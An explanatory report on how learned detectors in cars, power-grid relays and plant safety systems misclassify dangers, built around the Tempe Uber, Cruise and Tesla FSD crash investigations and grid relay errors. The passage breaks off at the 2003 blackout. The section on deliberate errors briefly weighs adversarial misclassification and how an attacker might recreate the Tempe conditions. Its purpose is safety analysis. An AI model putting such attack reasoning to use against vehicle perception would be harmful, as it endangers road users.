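# Misclassification by Learned Detectors in Power Grids and Transport: Fatal Accidents and Adversarial Error

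## How learned detectors work and where safety depends on them

A learned detector is a program trained on data to decide whether an object, a fault or a dangerous condition is present. Cars use learned detectors to find pedestrians in camera images. Industrial plants use them to detect failing machinery or open flames, and researchers are testing them in the devices that disconnect damaged power lines. Engineers train detectors when a danger is hard to define with rules. For example, nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. However, engineers cannot list in advance the errors a trained detector will make.

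A misclassification is a wrong decision by a detector. Most misclassifications are accidental, caused by glare, a worn sensor or a situation missing from the training data, but a person can also cause one deliberately. Either kind can hurt someone if a brake, a circuit breaker or a shutdown valve depends on the decision.

### From sensor readings to an alarm

An anomaly detector models normal behaviour and raises an alarm when a reading departs from it by more than a threshold. Take a pump whose temperature a sensor reports once a second. Engineers collect some weeks of readings from ordinary operation. They then train a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers, to predict each reading from the ones just before it; training means nudging those numbers until the predictions come close. In service the network predicts the next temperature, x̂, the sensor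 reports the actual temperature, x, and the program computes a score:

s = |x − x̂|

The alarm sounds if the score s exceeds the threshold τ. To choose τ, engineers run the trained network on normal readings held out of training and pick, for example, the value that 99.9% of the scores fall below.

Prediction error is one of three scores identified in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). The second is reconstruction error, for which the network compresses many simultaneous readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the originals from them. It learns to do this well only for combinations that occur in normal running, so it rebuilds the readings badly when a valve is closed but the flow behind it is strong, even though each reading alone would look ordinary. The third is a label, "normal" or "fault", which the detector outputs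 directly. Few designs for industrial systems use labels, because somebody has to label the training data by hand. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the examples most worth labelling are often critical failures or hazardous events, which are rare and costly to collect.

An anomaly detector therefore measures how unusual a reading is, which is only a stand-in for how dangerous it is. A plant that switches to a new product may set off alarms all day even though nothing is wrong. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warn of this kind of drift in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), their joint guidance on AI in the computers that run physical equipment. A detector can also miss a danger that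 builds up inside the normal range, because it gives those readings a low score.

Developers train a car's object classifier on many images in which people have labelled each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle. For each new camera frame, the classifier outputs boxes around candidate objects and gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for every category. The software keeps a box if its highest score passes a threshold. An anomaly detector would be of little use here, because a pedestrian in the road is not abnormal. But the classifier, unlike an anomaly detector, has a fixed list of categories, and it may mislabel or miss an object that does not resemble anything in its training images.

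### Missed detections, false alarms and the threshold

Both kinds of detector can fail to report a real danger (a missed detection, or false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false alarm, or false positive). For a given detector, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, with the share of real dangers caught on one axis and the share of normal readings that raise a false alarm on the other. A better-trained detector has a better curve, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

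Rates that sound excellent can be poor in continuous use. A day has 86,400 seconds. The pump detector makes one decision a second and is right on 99.9% of normal readings, so it is wrong on 0.1% of them:

86,400 × 0.001 = 86.4

That is about 86 false alarms a day from one detector on one pump. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, gives a target of roughly one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and watch the reading recover. The target works out to 144 alarms a day, and this detector alone would use up 60% of that. A hundred such detectors would produce about 60 false alarms every ten minutes, and the guidance treats more than ten in that time as a flood that no operator can manage.

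The rarity of real faults makes the problem worse. Suppose the pump develops one genuine fault a month and the detector catches it. The operator then receives about 2,600 alarms for each real one, so any given alarm has about a 0.04% chance of being real. CISA therefore advises comparing a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and not judging it on accuracy alone. Luo and colleagues describe a detector whose alarms were correct 70% of the time on data from a water-treatment testbed and 53.75% of the time on a second dataset, where nearly half were false. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when alarm rates are poor even in stable running, operators stop believing the alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them.

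Engineers have two obvious ways to reduce false alarms, and both make the detector somewhat less safe. One is to raise the threshold. Suppose the pump's normal prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the alarm sounds when the pump runs more than 3.09 °C hotter than predicted. This produces the 86 false alarms a day, and the detector misses a fault that adds 4 °C on about 18% of readings. Raising the threshold to 4.26 °C cuts false alarms to fewer than one a day, but the detector then misses the same fault on about 60% of readings.

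The other remedy is to sound the alarm only after three bad readings in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm at any given second falls to 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about one false alarm in 32 years. This seems to delay the alarm by only two seconds. In practice the gain is much smaller than calculated because errors are seldom independent. The glare or loose wire that spoiled one reading is usually still there for the next.

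Whether two seconds matter depends on the time margin, which is the time between the first chance to detect a danger and the last moment when acting can still prevent harm. Consider a car whose camera first has a clear view of a pedestrian at 40 metres, and whose brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h it needs 12 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 2.0 seconds before it must brake. At 80 km/h it needs 31 metres, and the margin is 0.4 seconds. A rule that waits for five consecutive frames, at ten frames a second, uses up all of that margin. The developers of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had built in a longer delay, of one second, to suppress false alarms.

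Engineers can also estimate a detector's false-alarm rate more precisely than its missed-detection rate, because normal readings are plentiful and real dangers are scarce. Luo and colleagues report that researchers often make up for this scarcity by inserting artificial anomalies into normal data or by simulating attacks. A published missed-detection rate may therefore cover only the dangers that the researchers thought of.

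### A car's brakes

A safety function is an action that brings a system to a safe condition, such as braking, tripping a breaker or shutting a valve. In automatic emergency braking, a classifier detects a pedestrian, tracking software links the detections from successive frames and estimates where the person is heading, and another program computes the time to collision. The car brakes when that time falls below a limit. The limit is typically fixed, but the rule depends on the learned classifier's output. If the classifier misses a pedestrian, the system will not brake for that person unless radar or another sensor detects them. Some newer driving systems use a single network trained to turn camera images into steering and braking commands.

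In cars, learned detectors already act without human approval. The driver of an ordinary car is a weak backup, with only a second or two to intervene, and a driverless taxi lacks even that. Regulation is pushing in the same direction, though unevenly. A US rule, amended in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles by September 2029. The rule sets performance requirements and does not require learned detectors, but carmakers rely heavily on trained classifiers to recognise pedestrians by camera. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation, later regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration have left carmakers unsure whether the rule will take effect, and in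 what form.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator that issued the rule, also included procedures for testing false activation. Braking hard when the road ahead is clear is dangerous if another car is following closely. Whether a "safe condition" is safe depends on the situation, and a false alarm that triggers a safety function can injure people, as a missed detection can.

### A grid's relays and control room

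A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it finds a fault, such as a fallen conductor. *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification* (Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos, 2026) puts the usual limit on a relay's response time at one to two cycles of the alternating current, or 16 to 34 milliseconds, which is too short for a human to take part in the decision.

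Fixed rules still decide when protective relays trip. A distance relay, for example, divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a fault is. According to the US laboratory PNNL, the relay sorts faults into zones by that distance, and relays without communication links use time delays to ensure that only the necessary equipment trips. The rule is simple enough for an engineer to check by hand. However, solar plants and batteries feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that supply far less current into a fault than a spinning generator does, so a threshold set for large fault currents may miss a real fault.

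*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2025) surveys designs for learned relays. In these designs, software extracts features from the measured waveform, and a trained classifier assigns the waveform to a fault type or to "no fault". The result becomes a trip signal, an alarm or a decision to hold. Across the 119 studies reviewed, accuracy was high on simulated data, but there was very little validation under real conditions.

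Speed is a further obstacle. Abukhousa and colleagues trained eight neural networks to tell apart 17 kinds of fault and cyberattack, using simulated signals from a small grid rich in inverters. The raw outputs flickered between classes, which would have set off false alarms, so the researchers averaged them over one cycle and accepted a label only when its average confidence reached 0.6. With this filter, the networks took 3 to 15 milliseconds on average to assign the right label after an event began. But the averaging has to wait for signal from 8.3 milliseconds after the moment being labelled. Several of the reported times are shorter than that, so they evidently exclude the wait. The computation itself took 57 to 89 milliseconds, well over the limit for a relay. The team ran it on a rented cloud machine, and purpose-built hardware would probably be faster, so this result counts against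 deploying these networks as they stand but does not show that learned relays are impossible.

Control room decisions allow more time, and learned systems are easier to introduce there as advisers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations. The operator still makes the decision, which protects against false alarms better than against missed detections, because a person can question a recommendation but has little reason to investigate when the system reports nothing. CISA's list of risks from relying on AI includes operators overlooking safety-critical information because the AI missed it.

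### A plant's shutdown system

A chemical plant or refinery normally keeps its shutdown system separate from the computers that run the process. A sensor measures pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit that engineers set in advance, and a valve closes if the reading exceeds the limit. Learned detectors are mostly used outside the shutdown system. According to CISA, they typically analyse control-system data for early signs of equipment trouble, so that operators can correct it, and predict when machines need maintenance. Some modern controllers also run small pre-trained models locally to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state, which is closer to direct control. CISA and its partner agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also say that large language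 models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

Some plant safety equipment contains learned detectors, and one has been on the market for about twenty years. The FL4000 flame detector, covered at its launch in New Equipment Digest's *Innovative Multi-Spectral IR Flame Detector With Neural Network Technology* (2006), replaced an expert's fixed set of conditions with a neural network, because detectors of the older type gave false alarms on reflected sunlight, arc welding and hot pipes. The network classifies signals from infrared sensors, and the result drives relay contacts that a plant can wire to an alarm or to a shutdown. MSA Safety's *FL4000 Brochure* (2024) rates the current model "SIL 3 Suitable". Safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the second highest of four, corresponds to a safety function that fails once in every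 1,000 to 10,000 times a plant needs it. MSA Safety's *FL4000H Multi-spectrum IR Flame Detector* claims that the network distinguishes flames from "the vast majority of false alarm sources", so some sources may still cause false alarms.

### The argument about deliberate errors

Engineers chose all these thresholds, delays and ratings mainly with accidents in mind. The argument that deliberately caused errors endanger life has four premises.

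1. Wrong detector outputs can injure people. This can be true without any attacker, and accident records bear on it directly.
2. People can cause such outputs on purpose, in ways that safeguards against random failure do not cover. A misclassification of this sort, produced by an input or by training data that someone chose in order to produce it, is an adversarial error. The pump alarm that waits for three bad readings filters out a stray glitch, but not a false reading that someone holds in place for three seconds.
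3. The effect survives in real systems. An altered image that fools a classifier on a laptop may stop working as the car moves closer, or a second sensor may correct it before the brakes respond.
4. Present evidence and standards do not yet rule it out. Tests that cover deliberate interference, or a certificate that rested on such tests, would weaken the case considerably.

If the third premise fails, the problem is confined to laboratory conditions. If all four premises hold, deliberate misclassification is a possible cause of injury that nobody has ruled out. Its likelihood would still be unknown, because it also depends on who would want to do it and whether they have easier ways to cause the same harm.

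## Road deaths and injuries in which a system misread what it sensed

Most misclassifications on the road hurt nobody. A car's classifier can lose a parked van for a few frames, or label a cyclist as a pedestrian, and the trip goes on as normal. An error leads to injury only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone is exposed, meaning near enough for the vehicle to hit them.
2. The error outlasts the time margin, so that a correct reading comes too late to help.
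3. The output controls the vehicle. This includes a missed detection that leaves the car to carry on at speed.
4. No other safeguard acts, whether a second sensor, a separate braking system or a person at the wheel.

The chance of an injury is the chance of the error multiplied by the chance of each other condition needed for the injury, given the error and the conditions before it. Good backups in a car can therefore make a mediocre detector tolerable, but without backups even a very good detector can make an error that leads to a death.

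This section covers three cases: a death in Arizona in 2018, an injury in San Francisco in 2023, and a group of nine crashes that US regulators were still investigating in 2026. Investigators have not described any of them as an attack.

### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

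The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The logs show no sensor fault. The software gave each object one of four labels (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and used the label to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been and began its prediction again.

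| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
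| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software starts a gentle slowdown |
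| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash. Some of the software's wrong labels for her were understandable, since a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a bicycle. Discarding her past positions with each new label did more damage, because a few of those positions would have shown that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from her movement if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout.

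The second part of the failure was a braking rule. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² or an increase in braking faster than 5 m/s³ (jerk). In an emergency, the car delayed braking for one second because Uber feared violent manoeuvres after a false alarm. During that second, the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator took over. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, Uber had designed it to sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

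The limits fix the last moment at which the car could have stopped. It was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 m/s. Braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and in that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and covers

20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.7 m

It then has 15.1 m/s left to lose at 7 m/s², which takes another

15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 m

The total stopping distance is 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. The deadline for a full stop was therefore about 2.1 seconds before impact. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, 3.5 seconds before that deadline. The software predicted her path wrongly throughout those 3.5 seconds, and at the deadline it classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

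If the software recognised a stationary obstacle in its lane after this deadline, stopping in time required harder braking than the limits allowed, which made the situation an emergency by Uber's definition. The car then waited a second, after which it would have had to brake even harder to stop in time.

Removing the one-second delay in braking would have saved the woman only if Uber had also let the car brake much harder. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing about 19 m/s and was roughly 22 metres from her. If it had begun braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h instead of 63 km/h. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, slightly less than it had, but brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so a slow impact seems more likely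 than none.

The car also did not need to stop completely to avoid her, because she was walking out of its path. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, and after the crash it simulated how that system would have responded to 20 variations in her walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these figures are optimistic. The system was off on the night of the crash because the car disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands.

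### How much the misclassification explains

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, almost exactly the period in which the software was changing its labels. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

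The board also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other factors were the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board left the wrong labels out of this statement but addressed them in its findings, where it faulted Uber for inadequately managing the risk from its software's known limitations, including its inability to classify the woman and predict her path.

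This ordering is reasonable for a test car. Its developers expected the software to make mistakes and put a person in the seat for that reason, so the failure of that safeguard is more surprising. But the misclassification mattered too, because the software would plausibly have slowed in time without help if the label had been stable, or if tracking had been stable under a wrong label. Uber seems to have reached the same conclusion. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes, to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable, and to leave Volvo's emergency braking on.

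The operator was also a less independent safeguard than she might appear, because people monitor a detector less closely the better it normally performs. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a person who watches software succeed for hours has less and less reason to look up.

The Tempe crash meets all four conditions. Misclassification was a necessary or nearly necessary cause of the death, but the crash does not show that misclassification alone can kill someone.

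### San Francisco, 2023

In the San Francisco case, the driverless taxi's worst error came after it hit a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in a traffic lane because oncoming cars blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan struck her at about 35 km/h and knocked her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

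Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the pedestrian. At 1.83 seconds it began to accelerate towards the side of the road, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It pulled over because its collision detector, which chose how the taxi responded to a crash, wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on the other road users involved, the apparent severity and the point of impact. In many cases the taxi would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Cruise did not specify in the recall report whether the detector was trained on data or followed fixed rules.

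Pulling over is a safety function meant to clear the road and protect the taxi's passengers from being hit by another car. Here a misclassification triggered it at the wrong moment, whereas in Tempe no safety function protected the victim.

The cases also differ in what a delay would have done. In Tempe, the system deliberately took no action for one second, which was part of the failure. In San Francisco, the taxi was already stationary and nothing forced it to move, but it waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi's video within five seconds and could see that it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software should have needed their permission to move, since it had recently been tracking a pedestrian who then vanished right beside the car. No single waiting time would be right for both cases, because the right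 one depends on whether the vehicle is safer moving or still, and the detector may be wrong about that.

A camera on the taxi's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi's body hid much of the space beside and beneath it from the lidar, and an error in the map also contributed to the taxi's decision to move. A detector designed for another purpose ended the dragging. Her body held back one wheel, the wheel spun, and the software responded to the loss of traction by slowing the taxi to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that response, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

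The taxi arguably should not have hit her at all. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead, and Cruise's technical investigators calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. Instead, the taxi sped up slightly. Its software had stopped tracking her steadily about two seconds before impact and labelled her a pedestrian only intermittently after that. It sent a braking command a quarter of a second before impact, in response to an unidentified obstacle in the road. That fallback had some merit, since it did not require the classifier to identify the object before braking.

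According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drove a million miles a month would have one every ten months at the higher rate and about every eight years at the lower rate. Road testing on an ordinary scale could easily miss a fault like this.

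Shortly after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) reports five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injury, and notes that the car tried to avoid the pedestrian each time. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because the recall dealt with how the cars behaved after a collision and because Cruise had by then gone out of business.

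The San Francisco crash fits the four conditions more clearly than the Tempe crash. The exposed person was already under the car, the wrong label led directly to the car's movement, and nobody was in a position to stop it. However, a human driver began the sequence of events, and it is hard to say how much of the woman's injury came from the dragging rather than from the two impacts and contact with a wheel.

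### Tesla's detector of degraded camera vision

Some detectors monitor a car's sensors instead of the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. As Tesla phased out radar, starting in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. If this software misses a problem, the driver gets no warning.

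NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in October 2024 after four crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* lists the conditions as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In the fatal crash, a 2021 Model Y struck a pedestrian, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) Crashes Investigated After Fatality* on the consumer site CarComplaints.

By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

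The failure to warn matters more than the number of crashes, because a driver who is warned in time can still brake when the car fails to detect the vehicle in front. As an invented example, suppose that in bad light the object detector misses a vehicle once in 1,000 encounters, and the degradation detector fails to warn once in 100. If the failures were independent, both would happen together once in 100,000 encounters. But both detectors depend on the same cameras. If glare that hides a car also tends to go unnoticed by the degradation detector, the combined rate moves back towards one in 1,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason.

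The case also fits the third condition only loosely, because the degradation detector does not steer or brake. It influences what the driver knows, and the driver decides. NHTSA is therefore examining the warnings as well as the detection. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and whether public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" match what the system can do. It also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. NHTSA does not quote the document, and the title alone proves little about what Tesla understood.

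Two of NHTSA's requests directly concern the threshold problem. In one, it asks Tesla for the size of the training data, the classification threshold and the counts of true and false positives for two versions of the detector, which implies that Tesla trained it on data. In the other, it asks what Tesla changed after April 2023 to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes altered the rate of missed detections. If Tesla did accept more missed detections in exchange for fewer false alarms, its answer could be the best evidence yet of how that choice affects safety on public roads.

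The investigation has not established a defect. Tesla's analysis was that a newer version of the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been in the cars. Nine crashes is a small number beside the 3.2 million vehicles that NHTSA is examining, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far those vehicles drove in poor visibility. The true count may well be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has also listed six more recent incidents to analyse.

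In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its more advanced stage of investigation. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one (E&E News, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December 2026 there was no public sign of a recall or of a decision to close the case.

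### Deaths that are hard to attribute

Investigators of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes had detailed logs and published much of what they found. For most crashes, outsiders have far less information, and first accounts can be misleading.

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman standing in her front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, as the Associated Press reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Four weeks later the NTSB released preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The driver had engaged the software, called FSD, but data from the car indicated that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a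 street with a 30 mph limit.

The driver's statement was accurate in one respect but misleading about the cause. The pedal data make a misclassification an unlikely explanation for the speed, but they do not explain why he pressed the pedal, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. A June count that included Katy as a death from automated driving would have needed revision in July, and a final report could require another revision.

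Even confirming that the software was on during a crash does not show what it did. Before August 2023 NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, was in use. It noticed a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. This trend is evidence about drivers as much as about detectors, because the software may have missed the hazard in such a crash, but the driver, who was supposed to catch the error, missed it too.

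NHTSA and Tesla also count crashes differently. A standing NHTSA order requires carmakers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was active within the previous 30 seconds. Tesla's own safety statistics include only crashes in which FSD was active within the previous five seconds. Senators Markey and Blumenthal criticised that choice in a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). NHTSA's July request about poor visibility uses a 15-second window. If a driver sees trouble, takes over, and crashes ten seconds later, the crash falls inside both of NHTSA's windows but outside Tesla's. The senators add that NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so the reports cannot be used to calculate crash rates.

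Redaction is the larger obstacle to establishing whether a system misread what it sensed. Two drivers died in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, after their Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit the cars. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). But Tesla redacted the account of what happened, the software version and the field showing whether the system was operating where it was meant to, calling all of it confidential business information.

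It is unclear from the public parts of the reports why the cars stopped. A detector may have reported an obstacle that was not there, in which case the deaths resulted from a false alarm. The software may instead have stopped the car because the driver had become unresponsive, or the driver may have braked. Each explanation has different implications for the safety of detectors. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) added three deaths that are similarly hard to explain. The reports on these crashes show that a Tesla system was engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

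These cases are typical of Tesla's filings. The trade publication Electrek reviewed 3,953 Tesla crash reports and found only two whose narrative Tesla had not redacted. One was blank, and the other said that Tesla had filed the report by mistake and that its software was not involved. That one report is weak evidence for Electrek's conclusion that Tesla discloses only what makes it look good. The senators say Tesla is the only reporting company that routinely redacts such details.

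Some reports also arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit in 2025 after it noticed numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had occurred several months or more earlier, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The fatal crash in the poor-visibility investigation happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it in June 2024.

### Has anyone died from a deliberate attack on a car's perception?

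No investigator has publicly traced any of the deaths described here to a deliberate attack on what a vehicle sensed. The NTSB did not list interference with the sensors or software among the causes of the Tempe crash or its contributing factors. In San Francisco, the documented causes were a human driver's collision, a wrong label and a map error. The conditions in the Tesla investigation were glare, fog and dust. For the deaths with redacted reports, the public record contains too little information to establish any cause, accidental or deliberate.

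These few cases do not establish that no such death has occurred anywhere. Crash records are also a poor way to find one. A log like the one from Tempe shows which labels the software assigned and when, so an investigator can see that a label was wrong, but it may not show why. If someone had altered a road sign to deceive a classifier, the log might look much like that of an ordinary error, and the investigator would need the sign itself or the camera images to tell the difference.

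Uber's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its automated test fleet include two in which a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. As far as the NTSB's description shows, neither pedestrian was trying to deceive the car's sensors, which would take much more skill than vandalism.

An attacker trying to reproduce the Tempe crash could choose a place where people cross and a time when the light is poor, and would need to sustain the error for only about 3.5 seconds. But they could not arrange for the operator to be looking at a phone or for another company's emergency brakes to be off. A driverless taxi has no operator, so the outcome would depend more on the remaining sensors and on how the software combines their data.

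## Blackouts and plant accidents in which protection or alarms misread the situation

Power grids, refineries and railways used automatic detectors long before engineers trained any on data. Errors by some of those older detectors contributed to many deaths, and investigators documented several cases in detail. The devices in those cases were relays with fixed settings, alarm software, a level gauge and a track circuit. None was a learned detector, but the accidents are precedents because they show how a wrong reading can lead to physical harm.

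### How a relay separates a fault from a heavy load

A distance relay is in effect a classifier with two labels, "fault" and "no fault". It divides a power line's voltage by its current to get the apparent impedance, which falls during a short circuit because the voltage drops and the current rises. The relay trips the line if the impedance stays inside a preset zone for a preset time.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the usual three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 extends well past the far end and waits one to two seconds before tripping, because it is meant as a backup to clear a distant fault when equipment closer to it fails.

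Zone 3 is where errors are most likely, because a very heavy load can produce the same impedance as a distant fault. Sammis-Star, a 345-kilovolt line in Ohio, had a rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes. At full voltage and full rating, each of its three phases carries about 2,190 amps at 199 kilovolts:

199,000 ÷ 2,190 ≈ 91 ohms

Suppose that other lines fail, so that the current on this one rises by 30% and its voltage sags by 10%:

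179,000 ÷ 2,850 ≈ 63 ohms

If engineers had set zone 3 to trip below 70 ohms (an invented figure, like the 30% and the 10%), the relay would classify the overload as a fault. Real relays also measure how far current lags behind voltage, because the lag is larger in a short circuit than under ordinary load. This helps, but a badly stressed grid can produce a lag similar to that of a short circuit.

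A smaller zone 3 causes fewer false trips but misses more of the distant faults. Delaying the trip by a second or two helps little, because an overload can last for many minutes. For this reason, many regions of the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above.

### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout that began with a missed detection in a control room spread from Ohio across eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people.

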